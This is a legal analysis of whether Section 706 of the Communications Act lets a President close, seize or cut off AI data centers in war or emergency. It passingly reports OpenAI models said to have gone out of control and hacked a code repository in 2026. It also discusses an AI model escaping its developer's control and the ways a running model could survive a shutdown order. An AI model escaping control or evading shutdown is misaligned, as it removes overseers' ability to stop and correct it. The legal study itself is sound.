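Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because some declared emergencies had lasted for decades. Under the Act, a President who wants to use a statute's national emergency powers must declare the emergency, publish the declaration and name the statutes involved. The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it sooner.

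These rules plainly govern subsection (c) when the President relies on a "national emergency". They may not govern subsection (d), which depends on war or a threat of war and does not mention a national emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations suggests that they do, since its communications rules list Section 706 first among their authorities and then subject all "emergency functions" to the Act. An agency cannot extend an Act of Congress by rule, but government lawyers would find it awkward to argue against their own regulation.

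A careful President would declare a national emergency alongside the proclamation and cite Section 706 in both. If the National Emergencies Act does not apply to the proclamation, the powers in subsection (d) are harder to invoke than those in (c) but easier to keep in force.

| | Subsection (c), in a national emergency | Subsection (d), in a state or threat of war |
|---|---|---|
| Does the National Emergencies Act apply? | Yes | Unclear |
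| Does the power expire without renewal? | Yes, after a year | Only if the Act applies |
| When does it end otherwise? | When the President or Congress ends the emergency | No later than six months after the state or threat of war ends |
| Can Congress end it without the President's agreement? | Only by overriding a veto | By concurrent resolution according to the text, but *Chadha* probably prevents this |

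### When the power ends

Subsection (d) does not specify who decides that a threat of war is over. Presumably the President does, and a President who wants to keep a data center closed has a reason not to declare the threat over. The 1918 resolution had a clear end date, the day the President proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty, but a threat that never becomes a war has no peace treaty to mark its end.

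Courts have been reluctant to rule that a war has ended. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court voted five to four not to question President Truman's position that the country was still at war with Germany three years after Germany surrendered. For Section 706, the Second World War ended only when Congress set a date for it in 1947, so the wire power lasted more than two years after Japan surrendered.

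Under subsection (g), the President may not take an action under (d) whose "force and effect" would continue after his power under (d) ends. Any closure of a data center under (d) would therefore be legally temporary, and the government would presumably have to return any chips it had removed. Even a closure of a few months may be enough to ruin a company whose competitors kept operating.

Congress probably can no longer use its faster way to stop the President, a concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the government had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, a former student, and the House of Representatives reversed that decision by its own vote, as an immigration statute allowed. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. Two weeks later,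 the Court affirmed a ruling that applied the same rule to congressional vetoes by both houses together.

The cutoff in (d) is hard to reconcile with *Chadha*, because a resolution would change what the President may lawfully do to a company's property. A defender could reasonably argue that the resolution only sets the date when a temporary power runs out, rather than reversing a decision, and that Congress may lend a power on whatever terms it likes. But Congress seems to have seen the same problem in a similar provision. In 1985 it amended the National Emergencies Act so that Congress needs a joint resolution, which the President can veto, to end an emergency.

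A developer might then argue that if the cutoff in subsection (d) is invalid, the whole subsection is too, because Congress might not have granted the power in 1942 without that check. This argument would probably fail because the Act has a separability clause, two sections after the war powers, that keeps the rest of the Act in force if a court strikes down one provision. The Supreme Court relied on a similar clause in *Chadha*. The House committee that proposed the wire power in 1941 also cared mainly about speed, which weakens the argument further.

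The President would probably keep the power, while Congress would lose its easiest means of ending it. Congress could still end it by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 1947, but a President who disagreed would veto the bill. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's national emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him.

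### War with a rival state, or a cyberattack by one

If American and Chinese forces were firing on each other around Taiwan, a state of war would clearly exist. A blockade, or an ultimatum backed by troop movements, would be a threat of war even before any shots were fired. Either situation would easily meet Section 706's requirement of a state or threat of war, so any legal dispute would be about whether the section covers the data center.

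It is less certain whether a foreign cyberattack that uses AI would count as war or a threat of war. That depends on the damage and on who is responsible. If a foreign military used an AI model to shut down much of the American power grid in winter, and people died, the effect would be close to that of bombing the power stations. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, a case about the President's wartime power to deport foreigners, Judge Leslie Southwick (2025) accepted that modern warfare can include "using computers to disrupt or even cripple an enemy". But he added that such an attack must still be comparable to an invasion or armed raid as people understood those in 1798, when Congress passed the statute in that case.

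"Threat of war" is broader than "invasion", so a cyberattack could qualify by making war a real prospect, even if it were not an act of war itself. But countries constantly spy on each other without going to war, so a foreign agency's use of AI to steal an American model's weights would not by itself be a good basis for a proclamation.

Conaty proposes that Congress define "war" in Section 706 by reference to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into combat, which covers hostilities and situations where involvement in them is clearly imminent. His proposal concerns the priority power in subsection (a), but the same definition in subsection (d) would distinguish the attack on the grid from the theft fairly well. Until Congress adopts something like it, the President draws the line, subject to whatever review the courts allow.

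### An AI race without hostilities

Suppose American intelligence believes that a rival government is months away from an AI system that would give it a decisive military advantage, but no one has attacked. The U.S. government could argue that this is a threat of war, because a threat by definition concerns the future and the rival would be likely to use such a system.

The problem with treating a dangerous arms race as a threat of war is that much of the Cold War would qualify. Subsection (d) would have been available almost continuously from the late 1940s, and its six-month limit would rarely have begun to run. Conaty cites a case from that period, *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC*, in which the court upheld a change to radio frequencies and referred to "the increasing menace of the forces of communist aggression". But the court treated that menace as the basis for a national emergency, which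 is enough for Section 706's closing powers only under subsection (c).

An AI race alone is probably not a threat of war, but it could become one if the rival country mobilized its forces or threatened to strike American data centers. A President in such a race would be more likely to take over a leading data center than to close it, since closing it would help the rival.

### A model out of control at home

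According to OpenAI, its models were out of control when they hacked the code repository in 2026, so the attack did not reflect anyone's policy, foreign or American. It was a serious security failure, but it is very hard to describe as a threat of war.

Subsection (c) is the strongest evidence against reading "threat of war" in subsection (d) to cover other emergencies. It lists "public peril or disaster" and "other national emergency" separately from war and the threat of war, so Congress did not think the terms meant the same thing. When Congress added (d) directly after (c) in 1942, it reused much of (c)'s wording but left out the peril and emergency triggers. A model that escapes its developer's control and damages American systems could well be a public peril, but (d) does not cover public perils.

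The ordinary meaning of war supports the same reading. In *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same* (1919), a dispute over the wartime seizure of undersea cables, Judge Learned Hand quoted a leading treatise that defined war as a contest between states through their armed forces. That definition is slightly too narrow for American law. The Supreme Court recognized the Civil War as a war although the United States never accepted the Confederacy as a foreign country, and after 2001 the government fought al-Qaeda, which was not a state. Subsection (d) also omits the words "foreign nation or government", which appear in the deportation statute that Southwick interpreted.

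The enemy in a war does not have to be a foreign government, but the Confederacy and al-Qaeda were both organized groups of people who had taken up arms against the United States. A malfunctioning AI model has no army or government, so a court would have to read "war" very broadly to find one between the United States and software.

The one realistic way for a domestic accident to qualify is for an American model to break into a Chinese or Russian military network. The other government might take this for an American attack and prepare to retaliate. The United States would then face a real threat of war, even though the accident began in a California data center, and shutting the model down might be the best way to avoid the war. A President could therefore act against a model that endangered foreign systems, but perhaps not against one that did the same damage only at home.

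### Whether the facility must be connected to the threat

Subsection (d) applies to "any facility or station" and requires no link between the facility and the war. The only safeguard is the President's finding that closing it is necessary. Read literally, the subsection would let a President who had proclaimed a threat of war over Taiwan close an AI data center in Ohio that had nothing to do with China.

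In 1919, Hand required very little connection between the seized property and the war. Some of the seized cables led to places far from the fighting, and the companies said they were already providing the best service the cables could give. Hand answered that modern war requires supplies and information from everywhere, and that the President could take a whole system if doing so made the important parts easier to run. The property only had to be suited by its nature to one of the President's constitutional functions, such as commanding the armed forces or negotiating peace.

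An AI data center easily meets that test if the government wants to use it. Closing one needs a different justification, because a closed data center is no use to the armed forces. The President would have to believe that its continued operation helped the enemy or harmed the war effort. This is rarely difficult to assert, since the enemy might be renting an AI model hosted there through a front company or trying to steal it, or the army might need the electricity.

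The best authority for requiring a real connection is *Sterling v. Constantin*, a 1932 Supreme Court case that Southwick discusses at length. The governor of Texas had declared several counties in insurrection because oil producers were ignoring limits on output, and he used the National Guard to enforce the limits. The Court treated his decision that he needed military help as conclusive, but it still upheld an order against him because no military necessity could justify restricting oil production.

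A President who used a distant war as an excuse to enforce AI safety policy would be in a similar position to the Texas governor in *Sterling*. But Congress had given the governor no power to close oil wells, while subsection (d) expressly allows the President to close facilities. *Sterling* would probably help a developer only in a blatant case, for instance if officials had publicly given a reason for the closure unrelated to the war.

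### Two rulings from 1919

If a developer challenged the proclamation itself, the case most favorable to the President would be *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the government's control of the telephone network under the 1918 resolution. South Dakota had sued to stop telephone companies from charging local rates that Postmaster General Albert Burleson had set higher than the state's. Its lawyers pointed out that Burleson ordered the new rates in December 1918, after Wilson had acknowledged that the war was over.

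The state and its allies argued that nothing had justified the takeover, and they attacked Wilson's motives. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider either point. It wrote that these were at most complaints about "a mere excess or abuse of discretion" and so were "beyond the reach of judicial power". Only Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, without giving reasons.

Wilson did not have to proclaim a war or a threat of one in that case, because Congress had declared war in 1917 and the 1918 resolution applied only while "the present war" continued. Conaty therefore goes too far in reading the case as giving the President vast authority to define "war". The Court refused to second-guess Wilson's judgment that the takeover was necessary, but it decided for itself what the resolution meant, including whether it allowed him to take complete control and whether it preserved the states' power over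 rates. A court that followed the case today would probably accept the President's finding of necessity but would still interpret the words of subsection (d).

Hand had reached a similar result a few months earlier. The government took possession of the companies' cables on November 16, 1918, five days after the armistice. Hand conceded that the companies' allegations, if true, showed no public need for the seizure, but he dismissed their case. The resolution let the President act whenever he deemed it necessary, and Hand held that "his conclusion is the single condition". He added that the war had not ended, because an armistice only suspends fighting. He also said judges could not provide the remedy even if the President had acted for purposes that Congress never intended.

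This is the most sweeping statement of deference in the older cases, and Conaty quotes the opinion as good authority. But the government returned the cables while the appeal was pending, which left nothing to decide. Chief Justice White (1919), in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, therefore ordered the lower court to set aside Hand's decrees and dismiss the suits without prejudice. A judge may still find Hand's reasoning persuasive but is not bound by it.

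Hand's reasoning also fits a takeover better than a closure. He distinguished laws that regulate private conduct from the government's temporary taking of property for public use. When an official applies a regulatory law, he wrote, a court may check whether the decision has some reasonable basis in the evidence. He refused to make that check for the cables because Congress was giving the President property for his own use. An order to close a data center looks more like regulation, because it stops a private company from doing something and gives the President nothing to use. A developer could therefore argue that even Hand's reasoning supports limited review of a closure order.

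### The Alien Enemies Act cases

The recent cases concern a different war power, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. It lets the President detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". On March 14, 2025, Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that people facing removal could go to court over the meaning of the Act, but it did not decide whether there was an invasion.

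On September 2, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled 2-1 that there was no invasion. Judge Southwick, who wrote the opinion, accepted every fact in the proclamation, including the disputed claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. But he held that a court had to decide what "invasion" meant and whether the facts the President described fit that meaning. Mass illegal migration and drug trafficking did not, because an invasion requires a military force. He also held that a proclamation would be insufficient if it announced an invasion without describing what was happening.

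That approach would suit subsection (d). A judge could accept the President's account of a cyberattack and of who ordered it, then decide whether an attack of that kind can be a threat of war. The armed conflict and the attack on the power grid would easily qualify, but an AI race might not. A proclamation about an American model out of control in an American building would be the most vulnerable, because the facts it stated would not describe a war.

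The panel's opinion is no longer law, however, because the full Fifth Circuit vacated it on September 30, 2025, when it agreed to rehear the case. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) dismissed the appeal as moot on August 13, 2026, without ruling on the proclamation, because the government had already removed all three petitioners under ordinary immigration law.

Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but wrote separately that he would have upheld the proclamation. In his view, the executive decides whether an invasion exists, and judges may not review that decision. He reasoned that courts don't review whether Congress was right to declare a war, so they should not review whether the President was right to proclaim an invasion. Ho's argument would protect a proclamation under subsection (d) from almost all judicial review. No other judge joined his opinion,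 though Judge Andrew Oldham, who had dissented from the panel's ruling, also thought the petitioners' claims failed on the merits.

The law professor Steve Vladeck, writing a few days after the dismissal, knew of no other live case in which the government was appealing a loss under the Act. He thought the government had deliberately let the litigation become moot because it expected to lose at the Supreme Court. That left no binding ruling against the proclamation or the theory behind it. Yet by all public indications, the government had removed nobody under the Act since March 15, 2025, which shows that judges can block a war power for more than a year without settling what it means.

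Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border* reported that the Supreme Court will consider whether another Trump proclamation of an invasion allows the government to deport people quickly at the border and block them from seeking asylum. The case concerns immigration law, but the opinion could show how much weight the justices give to a President's statement that an invasion is under way.

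### Why the wording of subsection (d) favors the President

The Alien Enemies Act applies when there is an invasion and the President proclaims it, so the invasion is a separate condition. Subsection (d), by contrast, applies "upon proclamation by the President that there exists" a state or threat of war. The government could argue that the proclamation is the only condition and that a court has nothing else to check. Predicting a war also requires judgment, and the President has intelligence on the question that a court does not.

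A developer's best answer is that if a President could call any danger a threat of war and no court could object, the list of lesser emergencies in subsection (c) would be pointless, because the President could always satisfy the stricter trigger in subsection (d) by using its words. Congress must therefore have meant "threat of war" to exclude some dangers, and a judge can enforce that limit without questioning the President's facts.

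The developer has the stronger argument when the proclamation describes no enemy. When it names a hostile government and a plausible danger, a court is unlikely to look further, and the 1919 decision in *Dakota Central* would give it a respectable reason not to. The practical protection is therefore modest. A President who wanted to stop a domestic AI project could cite a foreign government's attempts to steal it, which would make the developer's case much harder to win.

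### Whether a proclamation is in force

No proclamation under subsection (d) appears to be in force. Of the orders listed in govinfo's notes to the section, only the delegation to the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy remains in effect, and using it still requires a proclamation. The notes are not a complete list of proclamations, but one that gave the President control of the country's wire communication facilities would be hard to miss.

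The government could try to rely on an existing proclamation. Subsection (d) does not require a proclamation to cite Section 706, and in a March 2025 proclamation Trump accused Tren de Aragua of "irregular warfare" on behalf of Venezuela's government. But he proclaimed an invasion by a gang, not a state of war or the threat of one, and courts have already treated the proclamation with suspicion. A President who wanted to close a data center would do better to sign a new one, which could take minutes.

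## The radio and emitting-device power

A President who cannot plausibly proclaim a threat of war might turn to subsection (c), the part of Section 706 on radio. Any proclaimed national emergency can trigger it, and an out-of-control AI model in the United States could qualify as one. But the President could use subsection (c) to halt AI only if it covers the machines AI runs on.

The President might not need to declare a new emergency. When Truman invoked subsection (c) in December 1951, he relied on a national emergency he had proclaimed a year earlier, during the Korean War. A President today could try to rely on the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama declared in 2015 and later Presidents renewed. But Obama declared that emergency by executive order, while subsection (c) calls for a proclamation. The emergency also concerns attacks from abroad, so it would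 be a poor fit for an American model out of control at home.

### What the President may close

Subsection (c) allows the President to close "any station for radio communication", as well as any device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". That frequency range covers nearly all radio, television, radar and satellite signals. It also covers the clock speeds of computer chips, typically a few gigahertz.

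The sentence is ambiguous about whether a radio station must also be suitable for navigation. Truman's order applied that condition only to devices, listing any station for radio communication "and also" any device that met the navigation test. That is the better reading, because radio law had let Presidents close stations since 1912 without that test.

An AI server with no radio transmitter is not a radio station. The power therefore covers it only if it counts as a device, emits within the statute's frequency range, and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The first two conditions are easy to show, so the argument for coverage depends on the third.

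### Why Congress added devices in 1951

Congress worried that Soviet bombers could find American cities by following radio signals, as Japanese pilots had followed a Honolulu station toward Pearl Harbor. In early 1951 the Defense Department asked for power over signals that could guide an attack. A Senate committee considered the request in hearings on a bill to defend the United States "against attack", which a government catalog lists as *Emergency control of electromagnetic radiating devices* (1951). The trade press described the target as radiation capable of "homing" enemy aircraft and missiles.

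Manufacturers feared that the bill would cover ordinary electronics. Television sets gave off weak radio waves as a by-product, and engineers had spent two years working out how to measure them. According to Broadcasting Telecasting (1951), David Smith of the manufacturer Philco proposed covering only devices whose radiation carried more than half a mile. He also opposed giving the FCC more peacetime authority over interference, fearing that the agency might come to "control everything you do". By March the committee was considering a distance cutoff, possibly at five, ten or 50 miles.

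The version the broadcasters' association proposed that month had the frequency range but no distance limit, and did not mention navigation. Congress added the distance limit and the reference to navigation before the bill became law in October.

The dispute over television sets helps the government on one point. Television sets aren't designed to transmit, so the dispute suggests that "device" includes equipment that emits radio waves unintentionally. A developer therefore can't avoid subsection (c) just by showing that its servers' radio noise is unintentional.

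On the main point, the history favors the developer. Congress narrowed the bill to exclude weak emitters. A device must also be useful for navigation beyond five miles, a stricter test than being detectable at that distance. Truman's order, issued less than two months later, had the same purpose. It directed the FCC to plan how to keep hostile aircraft and guided missiles from navigating by American radio signals.

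### The LawAI memo

The fullest published argument for applying subsection (c) to AI takes up less than a page of a July 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI. The institute was looking for existing laws that might support a national program to track and license frontier models, and it deliberately included long shots. It ranked subsection (c) among the "somewhat less promising" options, behind export controls and the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defense.

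LawAI reasoned that the President could close or seize data centers and networked computers that run "AI systems capable of aiding navigation". It thought "device" could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centers that developers use to create and distribute AI. In a footnote, it said that many modern computers technically qualify because they emit radiation in the range the statute covers and "can be used as navigational aids".

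According to the same footnote, some servers used for training may fall outside the subsection because they send and receive data through optical fiber, and future devices that operate above 100 gigahertz would also fall outside it.

LawAI concluded that the power is "unlikely to be used" for AI oversight, because nobody has used it that way and it is unclear whether courts would accept the argument. This is a forecast about what Presidents will do, and the memo does not estimate how likely any of the laws it covers would be to survive a court challenge.

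LawAI also wrote that subsection (c) "has never been utilized", overlooking Truman's order and Roosevelt's earlier one on radio stations, though no President is known to have used the subsection against computers.

The caveat about optical fiber is probably too favorable to developers. The light in a fiber oscillates at nearly 2,000 times the subsection's upper limit, and almost all of it stays inside the glass. But the servers at each end have chips, power supplies and copper cables that all give off radio noise. The caveat about 100 gigahertz has a similar weakness, because a chip running faster than that would almost certainly still emit at lower frequencies, and the subsection requires only that a device be capable of emitting within the range.

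The larger gap is on the government's side of the argument. LawAI states that computers can serve as navigational aids but does not explain how. Either an aircraft might steer by a server's radio noise, or the server's software might help someone navigate.

### How far a server's radio noise carries

The first possibility can be tested with numbers. The estimate that follows is the author's own and is meant only to show the scale.

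The eCFR's *Radiated emission limits* restricts the radio noise of digital equipment sold for commercial use to 300 microvolts per meter at a distance of 10 meters, for frequencies above 960 megahertz. The limits at lower frequencies are stricter, so using this one favors the government. In open air the field weakens in proportion to distance, and the FCC's rules use the same relationship to convert certain readings from one test distance to another. Five miles is about 8,050 meters, or 805 times the test distance, so a server right at the limit would produce about 0.37 microvolts per meter there.

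The FAA's *U.S. National Aviation Standard for the NDB/ADF System* (1987) covers nondirectional beacons, simple ground transmitters whose direction a receiver in the aircraft can find. It requires a signal of at least 70 microvolts per meter at peak power throughout the area where pilots may rely on the beacon. Even the beacons with the shortest range serve pilots up to 15 nautical miles away. At five miles, the server's field is about 1/190 of the beacon's required minimum.

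A data center contains many machines, however. When their signals are unrelated, the combined field grows with the square root of their number.

| Machines, each at the FCC limit | Field at five miles, in microvolts per meter | Share of the beacon minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | About 1/190 |
| 1,400, roughly the number of racks for 100,000 chips | 14 | One-fifth |
| 35,000 | 70 | All of it |

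The biggest AI campuses would almost certainly fall well short of the last row, though they may have enough individual servers to reach it in theory. Every machine would have to emit at exactly the legal limit and on the same frequency, with no metal rack, wall or roof blocking the emissions. The subsection also refers to "any device", so the government would have to argue that an entire campus is one device.

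The comparison is imperfect because beacons use much lower frequencies than those covered by the FCC limit in the calculation, and different receivers need different signal strengths. GPS satellites, for example, guide aircraft with a field of only a few microvolts per meter at the ground. Receivers can pick that signal out of the background noise because it carries a known code with precise timing, which a server's radio noise lacks.

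A government expert could still testify that a sensitive military receiver might detect a large data center from more than five miles away and steer toward it. That may be true, but the same receiver might also detect many other buildings full of electronics. If such detection were enough to bring a building under the statute, the limit Congress added in 1951 would exclude much less than the manufacturers had wanted. The emissions argument is therefore weak for a single server and only slightly better for a campus.

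### Whether navigation software counts

Alternatively, the software could do the navigating, which may be what LawAI meant by AI systems "capable of aiding navigation". Subsection (c) requires a device to emit radiation and to be suitable as a navigational aid, but it does not expressly require the radiation itself to aid navigation. Suppose a server emits radio noise and runs a model that can steer a drone thousands of miles away by comparing the drone's camera images with a map. That server meets both conditions if they are read literally.

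The rest of the wording makes this reading hard to accept. A five-mile limit makes sense for a radio signal, which fades with distance, but a model's directions are equally useful at any distance. The frequency range would also serve no purpose, because a computer's radio noise doesn't affect how useful its directions are. And "navigational aid" has a specialized meaning in aviation, where the FAA's beacon standard uses "navigation aid", or NAVAID, for equipment such as beacons.

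The software reading would also cover far too much. Any phone with a map application emits radio waves and helps its owner navigate, so the President could close or seize nearly every phone in the country during a national emergency. For AI, the test would be unrelated to the danger a model posed. A model that was breaking into power companies' computers would fall under the subsection only if it could also help with navigation.

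The government would have its best case if an enemy were using a model in an American data center to guide missiles. Stopping that would serve the purpose Congress had in 1951, and a judge might stretch the statute's words to cover it. But the enemy's use of the model would almost certainly also amount to a state or threat of war, so the President would not need the looser trigger in subsection (c).

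### Changing the emission rules

Subsection (c) also lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules for "any or all stations or devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". This power is not limited to devices suitable for navigation. The FCC's emission limits apply to an AI developer's servers, unlike most of its rules on wire communication. In an emergency, a President could try to lower the limits so far that no AI server could legally operate.

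No commentator appears to have proposed stopping a training run by setting a radio emissions limit that no server could meet. The attempt would probably fail, because subsection (g) limits the President to amendments that the FCC could make itself. The FCC regulates emissions to prevent radio interference, and such a limit would have no real connection with that purpose. Applying it only to AI chips would make the pretext obvious, and applying it to all computers would also shut down hospitals and banks.

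A moderate tightening would be easier to defend, particularly near a military radar or an airport, but a developer could probably comply by adding shielding.

### The radio equipment at a data center

Subsection (c) plainly covers a data center's own radio stations, which may include microwave dishes that link it to another site, satellite ground stations and rooftop cellular antennas. In a proclaimed emergency, the President could close them or take them over without showing that they could guide an aircraft. If Truman's reading is right, the 100-gigahertz ceiling does not apply to them either, so subsection (c) would still cover a newer microwave link above that frequency.

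The government's published plans for subsection (c) concern this kind of equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations lists steps for the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy to take when the President proclaims a war or national emergency. They include giving the Secretary of Defense control of radio frequencies in areas of active combat and closing private stations that broadcast to other countries.

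Closing a data center's microwave or satellite links would rarely stop an AI system, because large data centers carry nearly all their outside traffic over fiber and typically use those links as a backup. The President may remove a station's "apparatus and equipment", which would include the antenna and the computer that controls it, but not the thousands of AI servers elsewhere in the building.

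The power matters more where radio is the only connection. At a remote site without fiber, closing the satellite link would have the same effect as closing the fiber line at an ordinary data center. Several companies have proposed putting data centers in orbit, where no cable can reach them. Closing U.S. ground stations could isolate one unless it had another route to the ground, such as a laser link or a station in another country.

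## What an order could require

If a court would treat a particular AI data center as a facility for wire communication, and the President has validly proclaimed a threat of war, subsection (d) lets the President change the FCC's rules, close the facility, remove its equipment, or give a government department use or control of it. These powers apply to facilities, not to AI models or the companies that own them. A developer with a copy of its model in another data center could keep running it there unless the President closed that one too.

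The table gives the likely effects. It includes two less direct measures: closing the data center's outside lines and giving other traffic priority under subsection (a).

| Action | Training run on one site | Inference service | Payment under subsection (e)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing FCC rules | Continues | Continues | No |
| Closing the facility | Stops, but can resume from a saved copy | Stops at that site; other sites may take over | Probably not |
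| Removing equipment | Stops until someone replaces the equipment | Same | Probably not, unless the government uses the equipment |
| Government use or control | The department decides | The department decides | Yes |
| Closing the outside lines | Probably continues | Stops for outside users | Probably not |
| Priority for other traffic | Continues | May slow down on crowded lines | No |

### Changing the FCC's rules

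Clause (1) of subsection (d) covers "any or all" wire facilities, but it would affect AI the least. It applies only to FCC rules, and the FCC has almost none about what a data center may compute. The FCC's limits on radio noise do apply to servers, but suspending them would only let the servers emit more noise and would not stop a training run or a chatbot.

Under subsection (g), the President can use clause (1)'s power to amend rules to write a new one, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, only if the FCC could lawfully adopt the same rule. It is doubtful that the FCC could do so for AI. Congress added this limit after the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended the bill in December 1941 and before enacting it the following January.

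A new statute might not bring AI rules under clause (1). In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (2026), former FCC chairman Hundt called it a near certainty that Congress will enact a law on AI labs and thought a bill on data centers highly likely. If Congress had the FCC write the rules, a President could suspend or tighten them in wartime. If it chose the Commerce Department, as the SAFE AI Act draft does for emergency halting orders, clause (1) would not apply.

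Suspending rules might be more useful when the rules apply to the telephone companies that serve a data center. For example, if an FCC rule required a company to give notice before ending a service, the President could suspend the rule so that the company could disconnect the site immediately.

### Closing the facility

The Act does not define "closing". A radio station closes when it stops transmitting, and a telephone exchange closes when it stops connecting calls. For a data center, the meaning could depend on why the statute covers it. If the signals between its chips are wire communication, closing the facility means stopping the computing. If the facility is covered only because it exchanges messages with outside users, the developer could disconnect it, claim it was closed, and keep training inside. A court would probably still require the machines to stop, since the same clause lets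 the President remove all the equipment.

Closing a data center would interrupt a training run without erasing its progress. Engineers save copies of the model's weights at intervals, so a sudden shutdown would lose only the work done since the last copy. The developer could resume from that copy when the order ended, or sooner at a data center the order did not cover. To prevent an early restart, the President would have to identify every site that could take over the run. Some might be abroad, where American statutes do not normally apply.

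An inference service can be even harder to stop by closing one building, because companies often run a popular model at several sites and can redirect users when one fails. Subsection (d) applies to "any facility", so a single order could name all the American sites, but every ordinary user would lose the service along with the dangerous users.

Officials who consider a model dangerous may want its weights deleted. Subsection (d) does not mention destroying anything, and subsection (g) forbids any action under (d) whose "force and effect" would outlast the power to take it. Deleting the last copy would be permanent. The government could reply that a deletion is over as soon as it happens and has no continuing legal force. But that reasoning would also let the President demolish a telephone exchange under a temporary power to close it.

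### Removing the equipment

Removing equipment makes it harder for a developer to restart after officials leave. Officials would rarely need to empty a building of 100,000 chips, which would take a long time. Removing the switches that connect the racks would stop a large training run, and removing the storage drives would also take away the site's saved copies of the model. An inference service may need only a few servers for each working copy of the model, but those servers cannot reach users without the switches.

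The drives are equipment, but the model weights stored on them are information, so a power to remove the drives does not clearly include a power to read or copy the weights or run the model. Encryption may make that impossible anyway.

Clause (2) also refers to closing a facility "and" removing its equipment. The President can surely close a building without emptying it, but it is less certain that the President can remove equipment from a building that stays open, such as one tenant's AI racks in a working carrier hotel.

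### Government use or control

Clause (3) is the most flexible of the powers. A department that controlled a data center could pause a training run, let it finish under supervision, or use the chips for its own work. It could switch off one model on an inference service while keeping the others available to hospitals or the armed forces.

Wilson's takeover of the telephone and telegraph systems shows how a department could take over a system without running everything itself. His 1918 proclamation left the companies' staff in place and let the postmaster general return any system, "or any part thereof", to its owners. The House committee reprinted the proclamation in its 1941 report, so Congress had this example when it wrote subsection (d). A President could likewise take over a whole cloud facility, stop one customer's training run and return the rest of the building the same day.

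An order could give officials control of a facility and its equipment, but that control would not clearly extend to a tenant's software, and the developer's engineers could resign. If the developer rents the chips, officials could turn the chips off but might be unable to decrypt the model, so stopping it would be much easier than examining it.

### Stopping one customer's jobs

To stop one customer's jobs in a shared cloud without a takeover, the President could argue that the power to close a whole facility includes the power to close part of it. A partial closure also does less harm, and a judge may be reluctant to read the statute as requiring more damage than the President wants.

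The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which considered the 2010 cybersecurity bill, doubted that Section 706 allowed actions short of shutting down entire networks. In a statement the committee published, Senator Lieberman called such shutdowns a "sledgehammer" and said his bill would give the President a "scalpel" for individual systems. His statement is modest evidence because he was promoting the bill.

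The older texts provide better evidence. The 1918 resolution let the President "supervise" a communications system and take over "any part thereof". Subsection (d) contains neither phrase, although the committee reprinted the resolution too. Subsection (c) lets the President take over a radio station "and/or" its equipment, while subsection (d) uses only "and". Read strictly, subsection (d) requires the President to take the facility and its equipment together.

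These differences may mean less than they seem to. The 1918 resolution covered whole systems, such as the Bell telephone network, so Congress needed words for taking only part of one. A facility is already part of a system, so Section 706 may not have needed those words. Congress may also have dropped "and/or" simply because many lawyers disliked the expression.

If a data center building qualifies as a facility, a computing hall inside it with its own network, rented entirely to one developer, could plausibly qualify too. Large training runs need big blocks of connected chips, so an order to close one hall might leave most other customers unaffected. A single job on shared servers is much harder to describe as a facility, since the provider's software can move it from one machine to another. To stop only that job, the President would do better to take control of the building than to close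 it.

### Safety tests and other conditions

Subsection (d) does not mention tests, inspections or reports, so an order that only told a developer to test its model would have little support in the text. Roosevelt's 1942 order added inspection and supervision, but no court reviewed it.

A department that controlled the facility would have a better basis for testing the model itself, because clause (3) allows government use "under such regulations as he may prescribe". Those regulations would govern the department's use of particular facilities, so they would not amount to a licensing system for the whole AI industry.

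A President could also close a data center and promise to reopen it once government testers were satisfied. The President decides whether a closure is still necessary, and the test result is relevant to that decision. The developer could refuse the test, but the data center would stay closed.

The threat of closure might be enough to make a company comply. Frederick Joyce argued in JURIST that the real problem with Section 706 is the leverage it gives the President, who could threaten to shut down mobile phone companies' networks if they carried certain content. Similarly, an AI developer might accept government testers to avoid losing a data center for months, and no judge would consider whether the closure would be lawful. The threat is weaker against the owner of a training cluster with little outside traffic, who has good reason to expect to win in court.

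### Cutting the outside lines

The President could avoid most of the dispute over whether Section 706 covers computing by closing the fiber lines into the data center. If a telephone company owns the lines, it has less reason to resist than the developer does, because the training run belongs to the developer.

Large sites usually have several fiber routes so that one accident cannot disconnect them, and an order would have to cover every route. It would also need to rely on subsection (c) to close any satellite or microwave backup. Subsection (d) would not let the President cut off the electricity, since power lines carry energy, not messages.

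If an order closed a data center's outside lines, nobody could use the model remotely or send its weights out over the network. But an employee could still carry the weights out of the building on a drive, and any copy already running elsewhere would be unaffected.

A training run with its data and staff on site could continue, but engineers elsewhere could no longer monitor or stop it. That is a serious drawback if the government is worried that the model is misbehaving. Some runs would still fail because their software needs an outside login system or because the model practices on live websites. A run spread across several sites would stall if the sites must combine their results at every step, but it could continue for a time if they synchronize less often.

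A fiber line that serves only the data center is easy to treat as a separate facility. If the data center shares a line with its neighbors, the telephone company would have to block the data center's traffic and carry the rest. That is close to the selective blocking that the Senate committee, in 2010, doubted the President could order. The President would therefore have a stronger legal basis for closing the whole line, which would also cut off the neighbors.

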